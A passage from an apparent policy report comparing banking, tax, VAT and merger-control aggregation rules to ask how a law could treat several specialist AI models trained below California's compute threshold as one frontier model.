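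The business day needs the most adjustment. If the run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days, the developer uses about 2.7 × 10^24 a day, so a daily total would never approach California's threshold of 10^26. A 12-month total would include the whole run, and also the four specialists if the developer trained them in the same year. But a developer who trained one specialist a year would stay below the threshold, just as the customer who returns to the bank on Tuesday does. A longer period would make this harder, but it would also count more work unrelated to the product. Even with a 12-month period, a company that trains a speech model and an unrelated programming model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would exceed the threshold.

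### The four specialists and the purpose offence

Suppose California made it an offence to divide a model for the purpose of avoiding its frontier AI law. Prosecutors could easily prove that a company training models of this size knew about the threshold, but its purpose would be harder to prove. The size of the specialists would be weak evidence, because each has only 60% of the threshold compute, equivalent to a series of $6,000 cash deposits. With the smaller shared base described earlier, each of the four specialists would have 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 99% of the threshold, and together they would look much more like Ratzlaf's cheques.

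Internal documents would be better evidence. If the company had planned a single large model, received legal advice about the threshold and then ordered four specialist models over its engineers' objections, a court could reasonably infer that it split the model to stay below the threshold. The court could also consider whether splitting had other benefits. A developer that accepted weaker models and saved nothing on running costs would have few other explanations for splitting. But the developer in the example would probably save money on easy requests, and could show a court the figures.

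The offence would cover some arrangements that rules on common control miss. The banking definition includes a person who acts "in conjunction with, or on behalf of, other persons", so similar wording could apply to independent companies that agree to train one specialist model each in order to avoid the law.

Legislators could not copy the rest of that definition unchanged, because it covers "one or more transactions" and any manner of evading the report. Applied to AI, it could make it a crime to train one model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below the threshold. Thresholds encourage developers to build smaller models, and this developer has done so, whereas a customer who deposits $9,900 and takes the other $3,100 to another bank still has the full $13,000. The wording of any purpose test in an AI offence would therefore have to require an actual division and leave developers free to build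 smaller models.

### Cash adds up and capability does not

The customer had $13,000 before splitting it into $9,000 and $4,000, and the split didn't change its total value, so a court can determine what the transaction would otherwise have been. The developer of the four specialists, by contrast, never had a larger model to split. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer would otherwise have trained one, and even then the four specialists would not be equivalent to it. Adding their compute gives the correct total for the resources used, but overstates what most such groups of models can do.

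Small models also have many more ordinary explanations than small deposits do. A developer may want to save money on easy requests, need a model that fits on a phone, or only be testing a method. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 products each combine several models and five of them were designed to avoid the law. A pattern test that identified four of those five and wrongly flagged 20% of the other 95 would flag 23 products and be right about four. The gas stations had the same problem, and it gets worse as ordinary reasons for splitting become more common.

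Few companies can train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an AI regulator, unlike the IRS, could examine each case, read the planning documents and hear the developer's explanation before imposing a penalty. But these companies have good lawyers, who would advise them to record an engineering reason for every decision. The offence might work best against careless companies and those whose employees are willing to testify.

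A conviction would also do little to make the models safer. When somebody structures cash, the bank's suspicious-activity report can still give investigators the information the missing cash report would have contained. If a court fined the developer of the four specialists, nobody would yet have tested what the four can do together. To require that testing, the law would have to treat them as one model and impose the duties the developer had avoided.

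## Tax law: looking through the form of an arrangement

Tax authorities and courts can treat the separate parts of a transaction as one and apply the rule that covers the whole. A regulator would have to do the same with the four specialists. Lawyers call this recharacterisation, because the authority goes by the substance of an arrangement instead of its legal form. It usually leads to a tax bill rather than a conviction. British VAT law has a version for businesses that split to stay below a threshold, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI rule.

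### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if United Mortgage had sold them and paid her the proceeds, she would have owed tax on a dividend. According to Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering*, United Mortgage instead formed a new company, Averill, on 18 September and transferred the Monitor shares to it three days later. In return, Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. Within days she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares and sold them. The tax code favoured corporate reorganisations, so on paper she owed less than she would have on a dividend.

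In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Gregory's plan followed the wording of the statute and that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any lawful means. It still ruled against her because the plan was not a reorganisation of the kind the statute meant. Averill, the company created for the plan, had done no other business, and nobody intended it to do any. The court did not need to rely on Gregory's motive, because the transaction on its face lay outside the law's plain intent.

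Averill existed for a few days and did nothing, whereas the four specialists would answer customers' questions for years. A court therefore could not dismiss them as empty forms. *Gregory* would be more useful against a developer that set up a company only to hold one stage of a training run.

### When separate steps count as one

American courts later developed the step-transaction doctrine to decide when to treat a series of steps as one transaction. The Tax Court, quoted in The Tax Adviser, describes a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may ignore the stops, and the IRS lists three alternative tests for when it can.

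Suppose a person can give anyone up to $20,000 a year free of tax. A mother wants to give her son $40,000. She gives him $20,000 and gives another $20,000 to a neighbour, who passes it on to the son a week later.

Under the **binding commitment** test, courts combine the steps only if someone was legally obliged to complete the series. The neighbour promised nothing in writing and could have kept the money, so the two gifts stay separate. Courts seldom use this test, since people can avoid it by not signing anything. The Tax Court thought that insisting on it would make the doctrine a "dead letter", according to California Tax Lawyer (2002).

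Under the **end result** test, courts combine steps that were prearranged parts of a single transaction, intended from the outset to reach the final result. A message from the mother explaining the plan to the neighbour would be enough to meet this test.

Under the **mutual interdependence** test, courts ask whether one step would have been "fruitless" without the others. The mother had no reason to give a neighbour $20,000 unless the money went on to her son, so a court would combine the gifts even without the message. If she had given the money to her daughter-in-law instead, the gift would have made sense by itself, and the government would need evidence of a plan.

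The tax law firm Wood LLP notes that the IRS and the courts have also long considered the time between steps relevant. It would be harder to argue that a neighbour who waited two years was acting as part of a plan.

In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the IRS argued before the U.S. Tax Court that three sales of land were one transaction. The parcels were sold below their value to a buyer that depended on funding from Congress. The sales did not meet the interdependence test because the buyer could exercise its option on any parcel without taking the others.

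### The economic substance test

In 2010 Congress wrote a related doctrine, economic substance, into section 7701(o) of the tax code. When the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Some courts had previously accepted a transaction that met either condition, as the U.S. Tax Court recounts in *Patel v. Commr*.

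That change would matter for AI because dividing a model always has real effects. The specialist models cost a different amount to run than one large model and give different answers. Every developer who divides a model would therefore meet the first condition, and cases would depend on the developer's purpose, as they would under an offence modelled on banking law.

A taxpayer who fails the test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the transaction was not adequately disclosed. On $10 million of unpaid tax, failing to disclose adds $2 million to the penalty. Liability is strict, so good faith is no defence. *Patel*, a November 2025 decision, also established that the taxpayer must disclose the transaction when filing the return, as National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*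 (2025) explains. An AI law could use the same incentive, and a regulator would then learn about splits that it might otherwise never detect.

American courts disagree about when the doctrine is relevant. In *Patel*, a couple had deducted payments to small insurance companies set up for their own businesses. The Tax Court held that before applying the two conditions, judges must separately decide whether the doctrine is relevant by looking at how earlier courts had used it in similar cases.

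Five months later, the Tenth Circuit took a broader view in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had found a gap in the 2017 tax reform and carried out a four-step plan, Project Soy, over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, a Liberty Global affiliate sold its stake in that subsidiary to the group's British parent. Because the sale came before the end of the tax year, the paper earnings were not subject to American tax, but they still let the company treat its $2.4 billion gain as a deductible dividend. It sued for a refund of about $110 million.

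Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, partly because companies routinely reorganise their subsidiaries. The majority replied that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend. It also judged all four steps as a single transaction, so Liberty Global could not defend the plan on the ground that its individual steps were ordinary. Judge Eid, dissenting, thought this gave the government a "blank check". The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case in August 2026, though three judges voted to do so.

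The majority's approach would stop a developer from defending each specialist separately as a normal product. But the regulator would also have to show that legislators had not intended the result. That would be difficult in California, because the findings in SB 53 leave less powerful models to future legislation, so a court could conclude that legislators had knowingly left the specialists out.

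### The European and British general rules

Article 6 of the EU's 2016 Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive is a general anti-abuse rule for corporate tax. Member states must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law, and the arrangement is not genuine. An arrangement is genuine to the extent that the company had valid commercial reasons for it that reflect economic reality. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that split a model to get both lower running costs and lighter regulation might well meet the purpose condition, because lighter regulation need only be one of its main purposes. The developer would argue in its defence that the saving was a valid commercial reason.

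The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, is narrower. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must show that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Lawyers call the second requirement the "double reasonableness" test. Under it, a judge who finds an arrangement unreasonable must still accept it if another person could reasonably disagree. Suppose a developer trains four specialist models from a shared base model and stops each at 99% of California's threshold. Under the same test, a judge might think this unreasonable but would have to let it stand if independent engineers could reasonably defend the design.

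Before HMRC can use the rule against a taxpayer, it must also consult an advisory panel of people from outside HMRC with experience in tax and business. Three members consider the case. Their opinion does not bind HMRC or the courts, but a court must take it into account, along with any HMRC guidance that the panel had approved when the taxpayer entered into the arrangement. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel decided against a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion.

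A similar panel could help an AI regulator, because judges know little about why engineers divide models. It would need members who understand model design and do not work for the developer or its competitors, and few such people exist.

### The VAT rule on divided businesses

Neither general rule covers VAT, which has its own narrower rule. The registration threshold, below which Liu and colleagues found companies bunching, is now £90,000, according to *VAT disaggregation* by the accountants Sherwin Currid. A business with a turnover of £160,000 could avoid registration by splitting into two businesses with £80,000 each.

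HMRC calls splitting a business to stay below a tax threshold "disaggregation", and divides most cases into three types. A pub might have separate businesses sell its drinks and its meals, a chain of launderettes might put each shop in a separate business, or a series of companies might trade in turn, each stopping when its turnover nears the threshold. The pub resembles a developer with specialist models, and the series of companies resembles several companies taking turns to train a model.

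Schedule 1 of the *Value Added Tax Act 1994* lets HMRC direct that named people be treated as a single taxable person. HMRC's *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, a manual for its own staff, gives the conditions. Each person must make sales that are subject to VAT, those sales must form part of wider activities that others carry on or used to carry on, and the combined business must be large enough to register. The separation must also be artificial. To judge this, HMRC must consider how close the financial, economic and organisational links between the people are.

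Until 1997, British officials also had to be satisfied that avoiding registration was a main reason for the arrangement. Parliament then replaced this purpose test with one based mainly on observable facts, adding the wording on artificial separation and links. TaxationWeb says the change greatly strengthened the authorities' position.

*Venuebest Ltd v Customs and Excise* (2004), a decision of the VAT & Duties Tribunals, shows how the test works. Venuebest leased a 90-space car park in Leicester and rented spaces to contract customers, mostly businesses. A partnership ran a pay-and-display business on the remaining spaces. Karen Lock was Venuebest's only director, and she and her husband were the partners. Venuebest had registered for VAT, but the partnership had not registered for the parking business. The tribunal assumed the partnership's parking income was below the threshold.

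The tribunal found all three kinds of link. The two businesses shared a source of income, a bookkeeper and a man who maintained the site, and Venuebest had paid for the partnership's ticket machine. The tribunal also considered whether independent businesses would have agreed to the same terms. The partnership paid £30,000 a year, plus insurance and rates, for an unspecified number of spaces. Contract customers could take as many as 70 of the 90 spaces, up from about ten in the mid-1990s, yet the rent did not fall when the partnership had fewer spaces. The tribunal thought no sensible businessman would agree to that, and upheld the direction. It made no finding about intention, because the law did not require one.

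But family ties and shared premises are not enough. In *Francis & Anor v Revenue & Customs* (2006), the VAT & Duties Tribunals considered a husband's hair salon and his wife's beauty salon in the basement. The salons shared a name, an entrance, a telephone number, a price list and gift vouchers, but the couple kept separate accounts and staff, split the bills equally, and did not manage each other's business. The tribunal held that close links of all three types must be present and overturned the direction. The officer had assumed that the salons had the same customers, when she could have compared their appointment books. The tribunal also gave little weight to the public's impression of a single business.

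A direction takes effect on its date or later, so HMRC cannot use it to collect VAT for earlier years. The officer in *Venuebest* accepted that the company and the partnership were genuinely separate and that a claim for arrears would have been wrong. To claim arrears, HMRC would have had to prove that there had been only one business all along. HMRC tells its staff that it has lost such cases because it had too little information to answer even weak arguments.

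A forward-looking direction suits AI fairly well, because a regulator mainly wants the developer to test and secure the combined product from then on. It works less well if the developer has already published the models' parameters, because nobody can take them back.

### Legal certainty

Rules like these make it harder to know in advance what is lawful. A developer can check whether a model used more than 10^26 FLOP, but not whether a court will find the way it was split artificial. Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a rehearing of *Liberty Global*. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that one of them, the American Forest & Paper Association, argued that companies relying in good faith on the tax code could face strict penalties without fair notice of the standard. The law firm Davis Polk agrees that the decision gives little guidance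 and says it is in tension with *Patel*. Because the Tax Court follows the precedent of the appeals court that would hear any appeal, the same transaction could face different tests in different states.

Liberty Global is a poor example of an innocent company caught by surprise. It went through sixteen versions of Project Soy and knew that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. The objection is stronger for a couple in Plymouth. *Pemberton & Anor (t/a The Sandwich Box Plus) v Revenue and Customs* (2005), a case before the VAT & Duties Tribunals, concerned a sandwich bar that a chef owned alone and a catering business that he ran with his wife. In 2003/04 the businesses had turnover of £49,274 and £8,601, together less than £2,000 above the £56,000 threshold. After Customs directed the couple to register for VAT as a single business, the chef wrote that they would close the catering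 business until they knew the result of their appeal. They won the appeal about 20 months after the direction.

One way governments can reduce this uncertainty is to offer clearances, which let a taxpayer describe a plan and get an answer before carrying it out. A developer would value this, since each specialist costs about $42 million to train at Heim and Koessler's prices. But clearances are generally unavailable on the questions where taxpayers most need them. The IRS normally refuses to rule in advance on economic substance, and the UK offers clearances for some company reorganisations but not under its general anti-abuse rule.

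Published guidance also helps. The Tax Adviser discusses two IRS rulings, from 2001 and 2008, that apply the step-transaction doctrine to specific sets of facts. HMRC publishes the three types of link but withholds its checklists on organisational links and finances. Detailed guidance would show honest businesses how to comply, but it would also show others how to arrange their affairs to avoid the links. An AI regulator would also have to choose how much detail to publish, though far fewer companies would read its guidance, and they would be better advised.

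The British panel gives taxpayers some protection from an overconfident official, but only after they have acted. Limits on retroactive effect protect them more directly. A business that misjudges the VAT rule has to register in future but owes nothing for the past, so an honest mistake costs little. However, deliberate avoiders also keep whatever they saved before the direction. American law protects taxpayers less. The district court in *Liberty Global* struck down the Treasury's retroactive regulation because the Treasury had not consulted the public first, but the government still won under a doctrine that courts apply to past transactions.

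### The four specialists under both tests

Under the interdependence test, a court would ask whether the developer would have trained each specialist without the other three. If the developer sells the programming model separately to software companies, that model has value of its own, like each parcel of land in *Klauer*. But if the biology model cannot analyse data without calling the programming model, and the developer never offers either alone, a court could reasonably treat the two as parts of one project.

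The best evidence would be the router's logs, which show how many requests need more than one model. A court could also read the budget papers. If the board approved each of the four models on its own sales forecast, they were probably separate projects, but a plan to cancel all four if any failed would mean they were probably a single project. Even if the developer won on interdependence, it could lose on the end-result test, because a plan to build a single assistant from four models might be enough to satisfy that test.

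Under the interdependence test, weak specialist models that need one another are more likely to count as a single model than strong specialist models that each sell well, although the strong ones may be more dangerous together.

The argument works better for the relay in California, where company A starts training a model and company B finishes it. If A never released its half-trained model and had no other use for it, A's work would have been fruitless without B's. A court could treat the two stages as a single training run carried out by whoever planned it, and the model would then have a frontier developer. The argument would be much weaker if A had sold its version for a year before B took over.

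The VAT rule concerns businesses run by different people or companies. If one company owned all four specialists, no direction would be needed, because VAT law already counts all of one person's taxable sales together. The links matter when four companies each train a specialist and a fifth runs the router.

| Link | Evidence that the five are one | Evidence that they are separate |
|---|---|---|
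| Financial | The router company paid for the training, or the five share profits | Each company raised its own money and charges a market price |
| Economic | The specialists earn almost all their revenue through the router | Each specialist has many other customers |
| Organisational | One team chose the training data and release dates for all four | Each company has its own managers and engineers |

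Investigators would find this evidence in bank records, licences, customer lists and board minutes. If tribunals followed *Francis*, they would require all three links and give little weight to the fact that customers see a single assistant.

An AI company could also make a bargain as bad as the one in *Venuebest*. Suppose the biology company spends $42 million on training and then licenses its model only to the router company, for a fixed $2 million a year. It would need 21 years to recover the training cost alone, which an independent company would hardly accept. But AI start-ups often sell at a loss to gain customers, so a bad bargain is weaker evidence that a company isn't independent than it was for the car park. The regulator would need to know who covers the losses. If ordinary investors do, and each company is free to sell its model elsewhere, the five companies would probably count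 as separate under the VAT test, however capable their product is.

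## Merger control and digital markets law: adding linked parts by rule

Companies that plan a large merger must notify the authorities and wait for approval. To decide which mergers are large enough, the authorities count linked companies and linked deals together under fixed rules. They usually don't have to prove that a division was artificial, as HMRC must, or that the companies wanted to avoid the law, as American prosecutors must in cash structuring cases.

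### Groups and two-year windows in the EU

Under the Council of the European Union's *EC Merger Regulation* (2004), companies must notify the European Commission of a deal if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. A second set of thresholds covers smaller deals that affect at least three member states. A deal is exempt if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, notes that a company's turnover normally includes that of its whole group.

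The group rule in Article 5(4) adds together the turnover of the company making the deal, its subsidiaries, its parent companies and its parents' other subsidiaries. Suppose a buyer has turnover of €40 million, its parent has €3.1 billion and another subsidiary of that parent has €2.5 billion. The buyer then counts as having €5.64 billion. The total excludes sales between members of the group, so the same goods aren't counted twice.

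Suppose this buyer, which sells throughout the EU, wants a business with EU turnover of €300 million, all of it in two countries. If it bought the whole business at once, it would have to notify the Commission. Instead, it buys half in March 2027 and the other half from the same seller in November 2028. Each half has turnover of €150 million, below the €250 million threshold. But Article 5(2) treats such purchases from the same seller within two years as one deal, which takes place on the date of the last purchase. The second purchase therefore counts as €300 million of turnover, and the buyer must notify the Commission even though it has owned the first half for 20 months. If it had waited until April 2029 to buy the second half, it would not have had to notify either purchase. Its reasons for buying in two stages are irrelevant in both cases.

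Recital 20 covers some deals that Article 5(2) does not. It treats deals as one when they are "linked by condition", for example when a buyer will take one company's factory only if another company sells its patents. A series of share purchases within a reasonably short time also counts as one deal. The authority needs evidence of a link, but the recital does not require the deals to have the same seller or set a two-year limit.

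The regulation uses two tests of control. The test in Article 3, which determines whether a merger has taken place, is the possibility of "decisive influence" over a company through shares, contracts or any other means. The test in Article 5(4), which determines whose turnover to add, is a narrower list: more than half of the capital, the votes or the board seats, or the right to manage the company's affairs. The narrower test is easier to apply but also easier to avoid. For example, a 30% shareholder with a veto over the budget might have decisive influence without meeting any of the conditions on the list.

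### Holdings and avoidance in the United States

Notification under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, an American merger law, is based on what the buyer will hold after the deal. The rule at 16 CFR 801.13, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, adds the value of the shares a buyer already holds to the value of those it is about to buy. If the threshold were still $50 million, a buyer that already held $30 million of a company's shares and bought another $25 million would have to count $55 million and give notice. Waiting between purchases would not avoid this, because the rule for shares has no time limit.

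For assets, such as factories or patents, there is a 180-day window. Mondaq's *Amendments to HSR premerger notification rules take effect* explains that the window runs back from the date the buyer signs a letter of intent or an agreement in principle.

Oddly, the two rules together can make the duty to give notice depend on whether a buyer acquires shares or assets first. According to an overview by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, a buyer that holds a company's shares and now wants some of its assets must normally add the two together, unless it reported the share purchase. A buyer that holds the assets and now wants the shares does not add them. Someone who wants $30 million of each would therefore have to give notice if the shares came first, but not if the assets did. An official example in the federal regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile,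 has the same outcome.

Anyone can read these rules and choose the convenient order, so the government also has a rule against avoidance, 16 CFR 801.90. It covers any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" (LegalFix, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*). The authorities disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In the rule's example, two companies plan a joint venture worth more than $100 million and, instead of giving notice, use a new subsidiary of one of them to set it up.

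This is a purpose test like the one in banking law, but a company that fails it must also give the notice and observe the waiting period it tried to avoid.

### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba Medical Systems, a maker of medical imaging equipment, in two steps, and paid penalties in both the United States and the EU for doing so. The companies split the deal so that Toshiba could collect the money before the authorities approved it. The deal was far above the thresholds, and they were not trying to make it look small.

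Toshiba had disclosed in July 2015 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. It needed the proceeds of the sale in its accounts by 31 March 2016, the end of its financial year. According to the Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019), the two companies were still negotiating at the beginning of March and did not believe they could get through the waiting period in time.

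Through their lawyers, they had another law firm create MS Holding, a new company with three shareholders and capital of about $300. On 15 March Toshiba replaced the subsidiary's ordinary shares with 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to buy about 135 million new voting shares. Two days later MS Holding paid about $900 for the 20 voting shares. The same day, Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options, and agreed that it would not get the money back even if an authority blocked the acquisition.

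In December, once it had the approvals it needed, Canon exercised the options for about one dollar. Toshiba Medical Systems then bought back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price. MS Holding had paid $900 and, on paper, had controlled a business worth $6.1 billion for nine months.

The American government relied on 801.90. It argued that the companies had chosen this structure to avoid the waiting period, so the authorities could disregard it and identify the real owner. Under the rules, the signs of ownership are the right to gains in value, the risk of loss, the right to decide how the shares are voted, and the power to sell them. MS Holding would receive the same price however the business performed, so Canon carried the risk. Canon had also announced in March that it was buying the shares "to make TMSC a Canon subsidiary".

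The government counted 159 days of violation, ending on 22 August, when the waiting period on the companies' corrected filings expired. The maximum penalty of $40,000 a day came to $6.36 million for each company. The FTC (2019) announced that each company would pay $2.5 million to settle. The companies admitted nothing, and no American court ruled on the theory.

The EU case went to court. Hengeler Mueller (2022), a law firm, notes that the Commission approved the acquisition unconditionally in September 2016. But in June 2019 the Commission imposed two fines on Canon, totalling €28 million, for failing to notify the deal before starting it and for carrying out part of it without approval. Canon argued that it had not gained control until December 2016, when it had every approval it needed.

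The General Court of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (2022), explains that Canon lost because companies break the rule as soon as they take a step that contributes to a lasting change of control, even if control has not yet passed. The first step contributed to such a change because without it Toshiba could not have given up the business and been paid by the end of March. After that step, Canon alone could decide who would finally own the business.

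The court decided whether the two steps were one deal by considering whether the companies would have agreed to each step separately. Toshiba would hardly have sold the voting shares for $900 if Canon had not been paying $6.1 billion for the rest. This is nearly the same question as in the interdependence test of American tax law, and the Commission could answer it without proving intent to evade. Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022) conclude in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* that companies need an express exemption from the Commission to use such a structure in the EU.

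Both authorities won, but the penalties were small. The European fines were about 0.5% of the purchase price, and the American penalties together were less than 0.1%. A company in Toshiba's position might have willingly paid such penalties to have the money by 31 March. An AI developer could also choose to accept the penalty if the only sanction for late notice were a modest fine.

### Deals below every threshold

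Adding linked parts together doesn't bring a deal under review if the total is still below the threshold. Turnover can be a poor guide to a young company's importance, and Wollmann's study of unreported mergers suggests that companies behave differently when they don't have to give notice. Authorities have therefore looked for ways to examine deals below the thresholds.

In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of genetic sequencing technology, announced that it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover, so the deal fell below the thresholds of the EU and every member state. After a complaint, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal to it under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request.

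Illumina completed the purchase before the Commission had ruled on it. After the General Court upheld the Commission's power to take the case, the Commission prohibited the merger, ordered Illumina to undo it and, as Legal Dive reports, imposed a record fine of €432 million.

The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2024. It ruled that the Commission may not accept a referral from a national authority that could not examine the deal under its own law, according to its press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). The General Court had regarded Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" for reaching every merger with significant effects on competition, but the Court of Justice found no such mechanism in the regulation. It reasoned that companies must be able to determine easily whether they need approval and from whom, and that the thresholds are important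 for guaranteeing this. The judgment also removed the basis for the fine. It came too late to save the deal, because Illumina and Grail had already separated in June (Van Bael & Bellis, 2024).

The judgment still allowed referrals from member states that have jurisdiction under their own rules. Some, including Italy, Ireland and Denmark, have a call-in power, which lets their authorities demand notification of a deal below the national thresholds if it might harm competition. TipRanks' *EU says Court of Justice judgment annuls decision to probe Illumina deal* reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in response that the Commission would continue to accept such referrals.

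It did so within two months. Nvidia planned to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Italian authority called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia then challenged the referral in the General Court.

Call-in powers reduce the certainty that the Court of Justice wanted to protect, though legislators can limit this effect. Italy's authority, for example, can act only if the companies have a minimum turnover and must do so within six months of completion, so a company can at least work out in advance whether its deal could be called in.

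Grail resembles an important AI model that needs little compute. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such models, but only one at a time. After *Illumina*, a regulator would be unwise to assume that it could extend that power to a group of models because the group has serious effects. Legislators would have to explicitly grant the power to designate groups.

### The Digital Markets Act

They have come closest to doing this for large online platforms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services connect many businesses with their customers. The Act presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

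A company might try to stay below the thresholds by dividing a service, for example by turning a marketplace with 60 million users into two with 30 million each. Article 13(1), in Prighter's *Anti-circumvention*, forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service to circumvent the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. Under the same provision, the Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. Article 13(2) lets the Commission demand any information it needs as soon as it suspects such a division.

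Under Article 13, the Commission can impose the gatekeeper duties despite the division, so the company gains nothing by dividing. An offence like the one in banking law would only punish the company for the division.

The prohibition still depends on purpose, because the company must have divided the service "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. But the Act also lets the European Commission designate a service below the thresholds, whatever the company's purpose, after a market investigation if the service is an important gateway between businesses and customers. A company above the thresholds can avoid designation by showing that its service is not such a gateway. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) describes this system as a combination of qualitative criteria and quantitative presumptions.

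The European Commission seems to have made little use of the rule against splitting. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes the designation work of 2025, when seven gatekeepers had duties for 23 services, but mentions no case under Article 13. Companies may not have tried to divide their services, or the rule may have discouraged them.

The Commission has relied on its other powers instead. In November 2025 it opened investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, both of which were below the thresholds. In April 2025 it released Meta's Marketplace from the Act because Meta had removed business users, leaving fewer than 10,000. Meta shrank the service on the measure the law uses rather than splitting it, much as a developer might train one model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

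Apple has gone to court over whether its App Store is a single service. The same kind of dispute arises over whether a router and four specialists are a single model. A rule against dividing a service cannot settle such disputes, because someone must first decide what counts as a single service.

### The rules applied to four specialists

An AI law could adapt each of these rules by replacing turnover or the value of shares with training compute. The table shows the results for the four specialists at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In the second version, four independent companies train one specialist each and a fifth runs the router.

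| Rule | One company with four specialists | Five independent companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group, Article 5(4) | Total of 2.4 × 10^26; above the threshold | No total |
| Two-year window, Article 5(2) | Above the threshold if it trains any two within two years | No total, because the developers differ |
| Link by condition, recital 20 | Above the threshold if at least two depend on each other | Above the threshold if the contracts for at least two depend on each other |
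| Holdings, 801.13 | Above the threshold from the second specialist onwards | No total unless one company acquires at least two |
| Avoidance, 801.90 | One model of 2.4 × 10^26 if avoidance was the purpose | Same, if the companies divided the work for that purpose |
| Division and designation, Article 13 | Designation possible if avoidance was the purpose | Doubtful, because no company divided its own product |

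The group rule and the two windows would be easy for a developer to apply, because it knows which companies it controls, how much compute each model used and when it trained them. It could calculate the total before training the next model, and nobody would have to investigate its motives.

A two-year window would also be much harder to wait out than banking's one-day window. The developer would need more than six years to train all four specialists without any two falling into the same window. If training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a competitor could match the first specialist after two years with about a sixth of the compute. Few developers would accept that disadvantage to avoid paperwork. Training the old model further would keep it competitive, but the new compute would also be counted.

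If the law followed Article 5(2), a developer would have no extra duties for its first specialist model until it trained the second, and the duties would then cover both. This is fair to a developer that had no plan for a second model, but the duties come too late if the developer has already published the first model's parameters.

The American rule on shares has no time limit that a company could wait out, but applied to AI it would eventually cover almost every developer. A company that kept 17 unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would reach a total of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. The group rule would also add unrelated models together, because it depends on who owns them and not on whether they work together. Merger authorities can tolerate such errors because the first stage of an EU review normally takes only 25 working days and most harmless deals end there. For AI, how serious an error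 was would depend on whether a high total required a short notification or a full set of safety tests.

Some of the arithmetic would also need to change. If four specialists share a base of 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP and each adds 4.6 × 10^25, their separate totals add up to 3.96 × 10^26, although the whole project used only 2.37 × 10^26. The law would have to count the base once, just as the Merger Regulation leaves out sales within a group. The regulation also divides the outside turnover of some joint ventures equally among their owners, but two companies that share a model can both use all of it, so each should count the model's full compute.

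A control test can also be easy to avoid. Suppose the router company owns 60% of the programming and biology companies and 20% of the other two. Article 5(4) would give it a total of 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. If it reduced one of the larger stakes to 50% and gave up any majority of votes or board seats and any right to manage that company, its total would fall to 6 × 10^25, even though the product had not changed. The broader test of decisive influence might still apply, for example if the router company could decide by contract what the others trained and when they released it.

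The *Canon* case would help against companies that are independent only on paper. If the router company paid the $168 million cost of training the four specialist models, took all the profits and losses, and had an option to buy each developer for a dollar, the developers would be in much the same position as MS Holding. A regulator could then treat the router company as the real owner of all four models. That argument would fail if each developer had its own investors with money at risk.

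Recital 20 covers slightly more cases because it doesn't require common ownership. If the biology company's licence took effect only once the programming company had also signed, a regulator could treat the two models as linked. But the companies could remove that condition. If each then sold its model to any buyer, and the fifth company bought access to all four at market prices, only the avoidance rule might cover the arrangement, and none of the companies would have intended to avoid regulation.

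Merger control does not need to cover coordination between independent companies because another part of competition law does. Companies that fix prices instead of merging break the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, which has no turnover threshold. AI law has no similar rule for independent developers whose models become dangerous only in combination.

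## Drafting an aggregation test for AI models

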